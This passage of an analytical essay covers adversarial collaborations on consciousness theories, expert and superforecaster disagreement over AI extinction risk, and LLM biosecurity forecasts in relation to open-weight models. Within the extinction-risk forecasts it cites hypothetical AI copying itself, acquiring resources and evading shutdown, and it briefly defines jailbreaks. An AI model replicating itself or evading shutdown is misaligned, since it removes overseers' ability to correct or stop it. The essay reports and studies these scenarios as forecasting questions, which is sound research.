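For the first question, the researchers trained a program to tell from brain activity whether someone was looking at a face or an object. It was right more than 95% of the time with electrodes at the back of the brain and about 70% of the time with prefrontal electrodes, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. These results were consistent with both theories. The researchers also tested whether the program could tell if a face was turned left, right or forward. It could do this easily from activity at the back, but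 not from prefrontal electrodes or prefrontal fMRI. With prefrontal MEG it was right 35% of the time, barely above the 33% expected from guessing, and some of that signal may have leaked from elsewhere in the brain.

This result counted against workspace theory. Participants could plainly see which way a face was pointing, so according to the theory, the prefrontal cortex should have been broadcasting it. Adding prefrontal activity did not improve the program's guesses, as Tononi's side expected from IIT. But this was a weak test of IIT, because the plan classed the prediction as non-critical for IIT and many other theories share it.

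The second prediction hurt workspace theory more. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed a burst at both the beginning and the end of an image. Many responded when the image appeared, and the same analysis found the double burst in ten electrodes in visual areas, so the method could evidently detect it. IIT passed narrowly. At the back of the brain, 25 of 657 electrodes stayed active as long as the image was shown, but information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second. The agreed criteria were lenient and required success with only one feature, such as category.

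For the third prediction, the team measured whether the rhythms of two brain areas were synchronized. Both theories' predictions failed. The electrodes showed no synchrony between the prefrontal cortex and the areas for faces or objects in the time window that Dehaene's side had specified. They showed some synchrony at the back of the brain, but it lasted less than 0.75 seconds, occurred only at low frequencies, and mostly reflected both areas reacting to the same image. The consortium called this result the most direct challenge to IIT. This prediction is also more distinctive of IIT than the other two.

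The team then tried another measure, which tracks whether two signals rise and fall in strength together. In the electrode data, it linked the prefrontal cortex to the areas for faces and objects at the time workspace theory predicts, but the links within the back of the brain were again too brief to support IIT. These results are weaker evidence than those of the registered test, because the researchers chose this measure after the agreed one had failed.

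An early commentary, *The Consciousness of Neuroscience*, concluded that "if IIT did not win, its contender certainly did worse." That is right if one counts failed predictions. But other theories share the predictions IIT got right, and the prediction most specific to IIT failed. Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

### How the theorists responded

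The article gave each side its own space to respond. Tononi, Boly and Christof Koch wrote that the results corroborated IIT's overall claim that the back of the brain is sufficient for consciousness. This goes too far, since every participant had a working prefrontal cortex and nobody switched it off. The three accepted that the synchrony prediction had found no support, but gave several reasons why the test might have missed it:

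- Only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, against 472 in the prefrontal cortex.
- The team had relaxed the registered rule about which electrodes to include, and so had let in some that were not active throughout.
- The synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than they had expected.
- Tiny eye movements might have shifted the image onto different neurons after half a second.

The first point is serious, and the consortium conceded that its coverage of those areas was thin. The second is much weaker, because Ferrante and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the active electrodes and got similar results. The third is not enough on its own to defend the prediction, since the low-frequency synchrony also stopped too early. The fourth would explain the early stop, but nobody had raised it as a problem beforehand, at least not in the criteria.

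Chis-Ciure (2026) reports in *No Support Beyond Reach* that Dehaene took the burst at the start of each image as confirmation of workspace theory and blamed the failures on the electrodes' locations and coarse signals. Dehaene also questioned whether participants had really experienced each image for the whole time it was on the screen, an assumption that all parties had accepted in advance. The complaint about electrodes is less persuasive here than it was for IIT, because there were hundreds of them in the prefrontal cortex and many responded strongly to the same images.

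A later defence of workspace theory, *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'*, counts it as a success for the theory that ignition occurs 200 to 800 milliseconds after an image appears, but the registered window was 300 to 500 milliseconds. The defence also objects that an experiment with only visible images can't test the theory's most central predictions, which concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing. This does limit what the experiment could show, but Dehaene had endorsed the design, and the consortium had planned its second experiment to cover that difference.

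Koch came closest to conceding. In 1998 he bet the philosopher David Chalmers that researchers would find a clear neural signature of consciousness within 25 years, and in 2023 he admitted he had lost. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* connects this to Cogitate's results. But the bet was about how fast the field would progress, so Koch could lose it and still believe in IIT.

### The pseudoscience letter

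The consortium announced its first results in June 2023. That September, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. They objected to news coverage that presented IIT as a leading theory that had done well in a test. In their view, the experiment had tested only peripheral claims that many theories share, not IIT's central ideas. Bayne describes 2023 as a low point for the field.

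Chalmers, who belonged to the consortium, replied that IIT has many problems but that "pseudoscience" was a wildly disproportionate charge. The critics restated their case in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. In Chis-Ciure's summary, they argued that the quantities researchers measure differ from the one in the mathematical theory, so the theory's core claims remain unestablished. Tononi and his colleagues replied in the same journal that the dispute was between two paradigms, one starting from what the brain computes and the other from experience itself.

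"Pseudoscience" seems the wrong word for people who had just registered a prediction, let others test it and published its failure. But the signatories were right that the experiment did not test phi. Tononi's opponents and the consortium agreed, as did Dehaene in his response. The experiment also did not test the computational idea behind workspace theory, but that theory attracted no such letter.

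### Auxiliary assumptions

A theory of this kind makes predictions only when combined with auxiliary assumptions. To predict an electrode reading from IIT, researchers have to assume that the network with the highest phi is at the back of the brain, that its parts synchronise when they influence one another, that they do so at certain frequencies, and that the electrodes are in the right places to detect this. If the prediction fails, it follows only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, and the theorist can choose which to give up. Melloni and colleagues had already described IIT's claim about the back of the brain as "auxiliary" in the protocol, and Ferrante and colleagues acknowledged that a theorist could revise such claims and keep the core of the theory.

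Blaming an assumption for a failed prediction can be rational. Suppose a theorist is 80% sure of her theory and, independently, 50% sure of the assumptions that connect it to an experiment. If the theory and the assumptions are both right, the predicted result has a 90% chance of appearing. Otherwise it has a 20% chance.

| | Confidence in the theory | Confidence in the assumptions |
|---|---|---|
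| Before the experiment | 80% | 50% |
| After the prediction fails | 69% | 23% |

The failure should lower her confidence in the assumptions more than in the theory, because she was less sure of them. But her confidence in the theory must fall too. Since a success would have raised it to 92%, she can't consistently hold that a failure leaves it unchanged.

The example also shows that a test is harder to dismiss when earlier work supports its assumptions. If such work had made her 95% sure of them, the same failure would have lowered her confidence in the theory from 80% to 40%. For IIT, earlier work would have had to establish that a dozen electrodes were enough.

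Chis-Ciure, who has worked with Melloni on how to score such tests, thinks that theories usually gain support from successes without losing it from failures, because supporters credit a success to the whole theory and blame a failure on a detail of the experiment, such as an electrode. He proposes that a success should count for a part of a theory only if the corresponding failure would have counted against that same part, and that the parties should write down which part is being tested beforehand. Cogitate's plan defined what would count as a pass or a fail, but not which part of each theory the result would count for or against. If the synchrony prediction had succeeded, the plan would not have stopped IIT's supporters from claiming support for phi.

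He also found problems in the plan itself. One part required the synchrony for images of every duration, but the detailed instructions left out the shortest ones. The final table of criteria did not restrict the frequency, yet both the published article and IIT's supporters treated the prediction as one about high frequencies. So it was still unclear whether low-frequency synchrony would have counted as a success if it had lasted.

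The consortium adopted the approach of the philosopher Imre Lakatos. He thought scientists could reasonably protect the core of a theory by adjusting the assumptions around it, as long as the adjusted theory kept producing new, testable predictions. By that standard, IIT's supporters may move their prediction to lower frequencies, but the revised prediction needs its own experiment, and the original one still counts as failed.

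A trial of an open-weight model would have the same weakness. If amateurs do no better with the model than with web search, someone on the cautious side can say that they were poorly motivated or didn't know how to get the best out of the model. If they do much better, someone on the openness side can say that the task left out the hardest parts of a real attack. Either objection might be correct, so before the trial the organizers should check how skilled the participants are and get both camps to agree on the task and on how far each result should change their views.

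### Later experiments

In the consortium's second experiment, people play an absorbing video game while faces and objects appear in the background, sometimes unnoticed. Pitts, Belonosov and colleagues (2026) presented results from this method in May in *Two stages of processing for visual awareness*. In a third of the trials, the game stopped and players had to say whether they had just seen something. The researchers trained a program to recognise the brain activity that went with a "yes", and used it to sort the other trials.

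Images that players saw produced one signal after about 220 to 270 milliseconds and another after about 320 to 550. A later wave called the P3b appeared only when players had to report what they saw, which suggests that it is related to reporting rather than seeing. The second signal comes at about the time Dehaene's side expects ignition, but Pitts and colleagues drew no conclusion about either theory.

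Another collaboration will test the same two theories on animals. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, including Tononi and Koch, published the plan in February 2026 as *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The researchers intend to interfere with the prefrontal cortex of monkeys and mice, which is a much more direct test of whether consciousness needs that region than observing it in a healthy brain. IIT's supporters also hope that recordings from animals will make up for the missing electrodes in early visual areas.

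A third project, INTREPID, compares IIT with two theories on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. The rivals began by writing a review together, *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (Corcoran, Haun and colleagues, 2025). One of their experiments concerns the blind spot, the part of each eye's view that falls on a patch of the retina with no light receptors. As *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* explains, IIT implies that differences in the brain's wiring should distort how people experience space there, even without any neural activity. This prediction is more central to IIT than anything in Cogitate's first experiment.

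INTREPID will also score its results by Bayesian model comparison, which measures how well each theory's registered predictions fit the data instead of giving a simple pass or fail. This scoring can't remove the auxiliary assumptions behind the predictions. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a study from the same project, points out that an experiment designed around one theory often forces the others to add assumptions before they can predict anything, and that their supporters then have little confidence in the prediction. The failure of such a prediction is therefore only weak evidence against the theory.

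None of this had produced a winner by late 2026, and some researchers had lost patience with the contest. Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, reports on an October paper by Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen, two senior figures in the field, who concluded that the grand theories had not proved worthwhile.

### What other researchers gained

According to Nautilus, Kahneman remarked that even if the theorists never change their minds, everyone else still might. Before 2023, an outsider who wanted to know whether the prefrontal cortex responds when an image disappears had to choose between studies by people who favoured a particular answer. Now there is a large study whose design both camps approved, and its electrode data showed no such response. Some other theories must also account for this result, especially those in which the prefrontal cortex supplies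 the content of what we see.

The consortium also released its data for anyone to use. *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* describes one part of the collection, which includes EEG recordings that the main article did not analyse. A supporter of IIT who thinks the team chose the wrong frequencies can search the data for better ones, but any finding will still need a new test.

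Other groups can copy much of the procedure, including using separate data to develop and test the analysis, and publicly listing departures from the plan. The seven-year timetable is harder to recommend for open-weight models. Brains did not change in that time, but most people would have stopped using a model years before such a long study was finished.

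## Forecasters and AI experts on the risk of extinction from AI

Unlike the psychologists and neuroscientists, people who disagree about whether AI will drive humanity extinct by 2100 cannot run an experiment to find out. They can only state probabilities, argue, and name events in the next few years that would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include the psychologist Philip Tetlock, has organised two such exercises, a large tournament in 2022 and a much smaller adversarial collaboration in 2023.

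### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, generalists with a documented record of unusually accurate forecasts. The rest were experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other threats. The 172 questions ranged from the price of green hydrogen in 2024 to human extinction.

According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, participants went through four stages of deliberation. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate, which gave participants a reason to share good arguments. Rewarding forecasts about 2100 is harder because feedback on such questions comes far too slowly, as Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*.

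| Median forecast for 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views. Yet the two groups often agreed about the near future. Experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035.

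Critics offered simple explanations for the stalemate. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months was too little time to discuss them alongside a dozen other topics. One participant complained that team discussion tailed off, and another that he had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. If these critics were right, better-informed people with more time should have converged.

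### Twenty-two people for eight weeks

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the follow-up, which took place in April and May 2023. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had stood out for good reasoning and a cooperative manner. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. The institute expected each of them to put the chance above 10%, and began its search for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

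Every participant forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or yearly economic output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

The skeptics started with a reading list of arguments for worrying. Both groups then argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and intervened on the forum when exchanges turned combative.

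| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, but the debate probably contributed little to this. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to react. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six gave the policy response as their reason, including one who went from 60% to 30%. Only one cited something that sounds like it was learned from an argument, which was how often other species died out after humans arrived. Five skeptics raised their forecasts and four lowered theirs, not counting one who corrected a typo. The study had no comparison group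 that followed the same news without taking part, so nobody can say exactly how much the discussions contributed.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the remaining gap: that the groups didn't understand each other, that they expected different things by 2030, that they expected different things in the longer run, and that they disagreed about matters much broader than AI.

### Whether they understood each other

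At the end of the project, the institute asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. Skeptics said that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is very hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. The concerned group attributed much the same arguments to the skeptics. The skeptics also knew that the concerned group worried about the difficulty of controlling AI, progress that kept beating predictions, and commercial pressure on developers to be careless.

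The match wasn't perfect. One reader pointed out, in a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary, that the skeptics' account of the other side omitted an important argument, that human survival would also require many things to go right. The researchers judged for themselves how well the lists matched, and they concede that there may be a deeper kind of understanding than the ability to summarise. They call their evidence against the misunderstanding theory "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another, and "moderate" seems about right. The evidence does at least rule out the idea that the skeptics had never heard the case for concern, since the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project.

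### How to measure a crux

Participants and researchers suggested about 250 events by 2030 that might change people's minds. The institute turned the best into 33 questions for quick forecasts of about ten minutes each, and asked participants to spend about an hour on four more detailed ones. For each question, participants gave the probability of a "yes" and their forecast of catastrophe if the answer was "yes". The researchers then calculated the forecast for "no", since a person's current forecast must equal the average of their "yes" and "no" forecasts, weighted by the probability of each answer.

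They then needed to compare the questions. *Value of information* is how much a person should expect the answer to change her own forecast. If C is a "yes" to the crux question and U is the catastrophe,

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

where D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)). D is a standard measure of how far a new probability p is from an old one q, and is zero if they are equal. The logarithms are there because many skeptics were moving between very small numbers, and a change from 0.1% to 0.2% can matter more than one from 15% to 18%.

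Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the probability of the catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her forecast rises to 28%, and if not, it falls to 15.7%. With base-10 logarithms, the value of information for this question is 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 = 0.0045. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.217 on the same scale, so the answer to this question is worth about 2% as much. That percentage was typical of the concerned group's better cruxes.

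The answer to a question can also have no effect on a forecast. The data in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* include a skeptic with the alias Eve, who forecast a 3% chance of catastrophe. She gave a 15% chance that AI would be involved in at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks by 2030 and that a security breach would kill or injure at least a hundred people. Her forecast of catastrophe would stay at 3% whether or not this happened. Evidence about cyberattacks could therefore be very important for open-weight policy without changing her view on extinction.

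*Value of discrimination* concerns two people instead of one, and measures how much closer together or further apart the answer to a question would move their views on average. The best question by this measure was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan how to replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. The median pair on this question was Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a concerned participant.

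| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that the answer is "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe if "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

To average the two possible gaps, one needs a single probability of "yes", and Blake and Yael disagree about that too. The institute combines their views by taking the geometric mean of their odds. Blake's odds are 0.15/0.85 = 0.176 and Yael's are 0.315/0.685 = 0.460. The square root of 0.176 × 0.460 is 0.285, which corresponds to a probability of 22.2%. The expected gap is then

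0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 percentage points

which is about 1.0 less than today. Rosenberg and colleagues report 1.2. The difference arises because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale like the one above, where it falls by 5.35%, and then take 5.35% of 22.7.

### What closing 1.2 points out of 22.7 means

The published figure, a narrowing of 1.2 points, is an average of two outcomes. A "yes" would widen the gap between Yael and Blake by 7.6 points, and a "no" would narrow it by 3.5. Nearly all of the change would come from Yael, since Blake's forecast changes by at most 0.02 points. In the likelier case, years pass without the dangerous abilities appearing and Yael becomes a little less worried.

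The figure is also small for a more general reason. Using Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap is 0.315 × 30.3 + 0.685 × 19.2 = 22.7, the same as it is now. Using Blake's 15%, it is 20.9. Someone with consistent forecasts can't expect evidence to move her in a particular direction, because if she did, she should have moved already. So if two people agree on how likely each answer is, and the same person will be more worried whatever the answer, they can't expect the gap between them to shrink. The gap shrinks on average when both find the same answer worrying and the more worried person also thinks that answer is more likely.

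In another pair, Flint, a skeptic, gave the METR question a 1% chance of a "yes", and Riley, who was concerned, gave it 55%. The institute calculated that the answer would remove 23% of their disagreement on average. Before a trial of open-weight models, the two camps should therefore write down what they think it will find. If they make the same prediction, everyone may still learn something from the trial, but the camps have no reason to expect it to reduce their disagreement.

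The skeptics' low starting estimates further limited how much they could expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The median skeptic would have gone from 0.1% to 1% after a "yes" on the METR question, but gave a "yes" only a 1% chance, so this tenfold increase adds almost nothing to the expected change.

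The 5% figure is disappointing, but it doesn't show that the participants were closed-minded. The question was one of dozens, it resolves 70 years before the event it is meant to help predict, and nobody forecast what they would think if several surprising things happened together.

### Which questions mattered

Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like its own members would change their minds. For skeptics, it was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the probability of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, would say they had halved their estimates. That news would not have changed the median skeptic's estimate at all, and one skeptic explained, "They seem to think very differently to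 me."

This need not be tribal, because if people whose reasoning you trust change their minds, they have probably seen something that would convince you too. But it suggests that more people in each camp will accept a result on open weights if someone they already respect has accepted it.

Several popular topics were nearly useless as cruxes. The median person in each group would not change their forecast if the US economy grew by an average of 4% a year until 2030, if the US government required AI systems to be tested before deployment, or if AI became a partisan issue. World economic growth above 15% in a single year before 2070 mattered a great deal to the concerned group, but participants disagreed about what it would mean. Ten of the 22 participants would become more worried and eight would become less worried, because such growth might mean either that AI was dangerously powerful or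 that people had learned to control it.

One should not trust any of these numbers too far. In ten-minute forecasts, the concerned group gave a median 37% chance of catastrophe if AI caused two separate disasters by 2030 with large and growing death tolls. When they spent an hour on a version of the question, the median was 17%, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. After more thought, they treated the disasters as mildly reassuring rather than alarming. Concerned participants also often said that particular policies would barely affect their forecasts, but several then cut their forecasts substantially when policymakers started paying attention. This is a rare direct check on whether people can predict what will change their minds, and the participants did not do well on it.

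The wording also left room for disagreement. One skeptic objected that a model might count as able to replicate itself even if the answer was "Yes, but only barely". Someone who expects AI to be harmless will imagine that kind of "yes", while someone who expects it to be dangerous will imagine a model that a government can't switch off. They could give very different conditional forecasts and still react the same way if a particular event actually happened.

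### Later dates and lesser disasters

The groups agreed on more than their headline forecasts suggest. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. The median forecasts were 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned group. At a participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a very large fall in human well-being because of AI.

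| Median chance of at least one of these outcomes | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Over the whole period | 40% | 30% |

(The rows don't add up exactly because each is a separate median.) The concerned group expected most of the danger to come soon and little of it later, while the skeptics spread it over centuries. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic expected this in 2450. Skeptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and perhaps a decision not to deploy powerful AI widely.

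Rosenberg and colleagues call this substantial evidence that the disagreement shrinks over longer horizons. The estimates do get closer, but partly because the question is much broader, and two groups can reach 30% and 40% while imagining quite different disasters. There is also no evidence that anyone can forecast over a thousand years. The finding is still useful because it shows that "skeptic" was a poor label for many of these people, one of whom said that a 1% risk was high.

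The survey's forecasts about misuse are the most relevant to open weights. The groups differed most on the chance of AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100, at 12% against 0.02% for the skeptics, a factor of 600. They differed by a factor of about 17 on the chance of humans using AI to cause extinction, at 0.5% against 0.03%. The skeptics were more pessimistic about misuse causing a large fall in well-being, at 4% against 2%. Much of the gap therefore concerns the goals AI systems would have, and a dispute about misuse by people may be easier to narrow.

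### Which claims are extraordinary

Even after accounting for all this, the groups reasoned differently. Both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics thought it was extraordinary to claim that AI would kill everyone, since humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years and technologies usually spread slowly. The concerned group pointed out that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived, and found it extraordinary to claim that humans would go on living safely beside something much more intelligent.

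The groups' calculations differ in the same way. A skeptic lists the steps to extinction and multiplies their probabilities. Four steps at 20% each, for example, give a 0.16% chance of extinction. A concerned participant lists what has to go right for humanity to survive and multiplies those probabilities. Four steps at 80% each give only a 41% chance of survival. Both calculations are valid if every step is necessary and each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The groups disagree about which outcome needs the long chain of events.

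Rosenberg and colleagues describe this as a difference in worldview, with the concerned group more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments. One reader of the institute's summary pointed out that this is a worldview only if the group reasons the same way about other subjects, and that otherwise it could be special pleading for an idea they are attached to. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why, so the group may make long arguments because of their position rather than their personalities. The researchers asked participants only about AI, so the results can't show which explanation is right.

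### Recruitment, effort and the choice of question

The institute chose participants for their disagreement, so the results are weak evidence of how experts in general would respond to such a debate. The skeptics had already spent four months in a tournament full of people making the opposite case, and had still put the risk below 1%. They were selected partly for not having been persuaded, so it is unsurprising that eight more weeks did little to change their views. The concerned participants came largely through the network of a funder with a known interest in AI risk. However, studying a disagreement requires people who disagree, and the recruitment did address the complaint that the tournament had lacked people who could make the case for AI risk well. Several of the concerned participants also had good forecasting records.

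The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Skeptics had extra reading and three question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The concerned group had no equivalent instruction in the skeptics' arguments. This looks more like an attempt to educate one side than an equal exchange. But if unfamiliarity with the arguments for concern had caused the disagreement, the skeptics should have changed their views the most, and they barely changed them.

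Skeptics emphasized how hard it would be for AI to kill the last survivors, so the institute also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The skeptics' median was 1% and the other group's was 32%. These medians are closer in relative terms than those for extinction, but they are still far apart, so the disagreement was not mainly about whether a few people in remote places would survive.

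CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* makes a more basic objection, that a single probability hides the difference between randomness and ignorance. Suppose you know that one side of a die has a star and that three other sides might have one. The chance of rolling a star is then at least 1 in 6 and at most 4 in 6. Two people with this same knowledge would seem to disagree if one reported only the lower number and the other only the higher. Some of the gap between skeptics and concerned participants may arise this way. But giving a range instead makes conditional forecasts harder to compare, and measures like value of information need single numbers.

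The institute thought better cruxes might exist and invited readers to find them. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes another of its projects, which had already supplied some candidate cruxes for the 2023 collaboration. The researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and drew 75 questions from the interviews. Starting with interviews makes sense, because people may not know what would change their minds until someone presses them.

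### Checking the tournament's forecasts

If neither side can persuade the other, an outsider might believe whichever side has the better record. One reader of the 2023 results said that if an argument fails to persuade people selected for good forecasting, it probably isn't a good one. By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had been answered, so the institute could test part of this idea.

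According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. But both greatly underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Ratio |
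|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| AI reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The last column is a likelihood ratio in favour of the experts. The four ratios multiply to about 65 to 1, but a forecaster who underestimated the general pace of AI would get all four questions wrong, so the evidence is probably closer in strength to one or two of these results. The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

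This weakens the case for trusting the superforecasters on their record alone. They earned their title mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within a couple of years, and their skill did not carry over well to AI. But this doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction. In 2023, the skeptics already thought very capable AI was 90% likely by 2100. Faster progress weakens their argument that the century is too short, but not their arguments that AI may have no reason to kill everyone or that doing so may be too hard.

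The institute also found that participants who were more accurate on the 38 questions were not consistently more or less worried about the long run. Individual superforecasters and experts clearly beat educated members of the public, but they did not clearly beat simple rules that assume no change or extend the current trend. Those rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that never happened, and the no-change rule would be a poor way to forecast AI. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, so an outsider had more to gain from combining the groups' forecasts than from choosing one group.

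A track record is more useful when the questions resemble the one that matters and the answers come quickly. Forecasts about what people can do with a particular model are better than forecasts about 2100 in both respects, and the institute has since collected some on biological weapons. In November 2025 it also introduced a panel that questions the same AI experts repeatedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that this may show which experts change their minds appropriately in response to new evidence. For the 2023 participants, most of the evidence is due in 2030, when Blake and Yael can compare their views with the ones they predicted they would hold.

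## Biosecurity forecasts before and after a laboratory trial

Blake and Yael must wait years for an answer, but biosecurity researchers have had some answers within months. In the winter of 2024–25, experts forecast how much certain AI abilities would raise the risk of a human-caused epidemic, and AI turned out to have one of those abilities already. The following summer, a laboratory trial measured how much AI helped beginners. Seventy-seven people forecast its result, and most forecast again after seeing it.

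### The 2025 survey

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%.

The respondents also gave forecasts conditional on each of thirteen capabilities that AI might gain. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. If AI could do that, the median expert put the risk at 1.5%, an increase of 1.2 percentage points, or at least 0.012 × 100,000 = 1,200 expected deaths a year.

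Most respondents did not expect AI to match top virologists on the test until after 2030. TIME reported in July 2025 that they had answered between December 2024 and February 2025, without knowing that Seth Donoughe, who co-wrote the survey, was already giving AI models the same test. Donoughe is at SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics. By April 2025, his team had found that OpenAI's o3 matched the top virologists.

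TIME's headline was that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely. This follows only if the experts would stand by their conditional forecasts once the condition came true, and a later survey gives some reason for doubt. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report the forecasts that 77 superforecasters and experts gave later in 2025, when o3's result was public. They were asked about a slightly broader event, an outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Their median forecast was still 0.3%.

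The two groups of respondents differed, so this doesn't prove that anyone went back on a forecast. But someone who expects AI to pass a test in 2032, and is asked to imagine it passing in 2026, will probably imagine that AI has improved very fast in every way. If a model then passes the test and the rest of the world looks much as it did before, that person could easily change their forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran both surveys, told TIME that it planned to question the original experts again, which would be a much better check.

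Past biological attacks provide little evidence about whether 0.3% is right. Steph Batalis of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen in history.

### Closed weights as part of a package

One part of the survey directly concerned open weights. Respondents estimated the yearly risk in a world where AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make living influenza virus, and the median expert estimate was 1.25%. The median fell to 0.4% when respondents assumed that the world had also taken some precautions.

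This drop can't be attributed to closed weights alone. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's memo *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the 0.4% figure assumes that the most capable models have both closed weights and protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. It also assumes that the major economies require companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and orders.

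Neither the memo nor the online summary, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives a separate estimate for closed weights. Their lists of key findings also omit closed weights and mention only "anti-jailbreaking measures" and the screening law. So we can't tell from the survey how much risk these experts think open weights add.

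One more question would not have been enough to find out, because closed weights and jailbreak protection depend on each other. Protection achieves little if anyone can download the model and strip it out, and closing the weights achieves little if anyone can talk the closed model round. An invented set of forecasts shows the problem:

| Yearly risk of an epidemic | Open weights | Closed weights |
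|---|---|---|
| Weak jailbreak protection | 1.25% | 1.15% |
| Strong jailbreak protection | 1.20% | 0.70% |

Closing the weights lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points in the first row and 0.5 in the second. A supporter of openness could quote the first figure and a supporter of caution the second, even though they agree about everything in the table.

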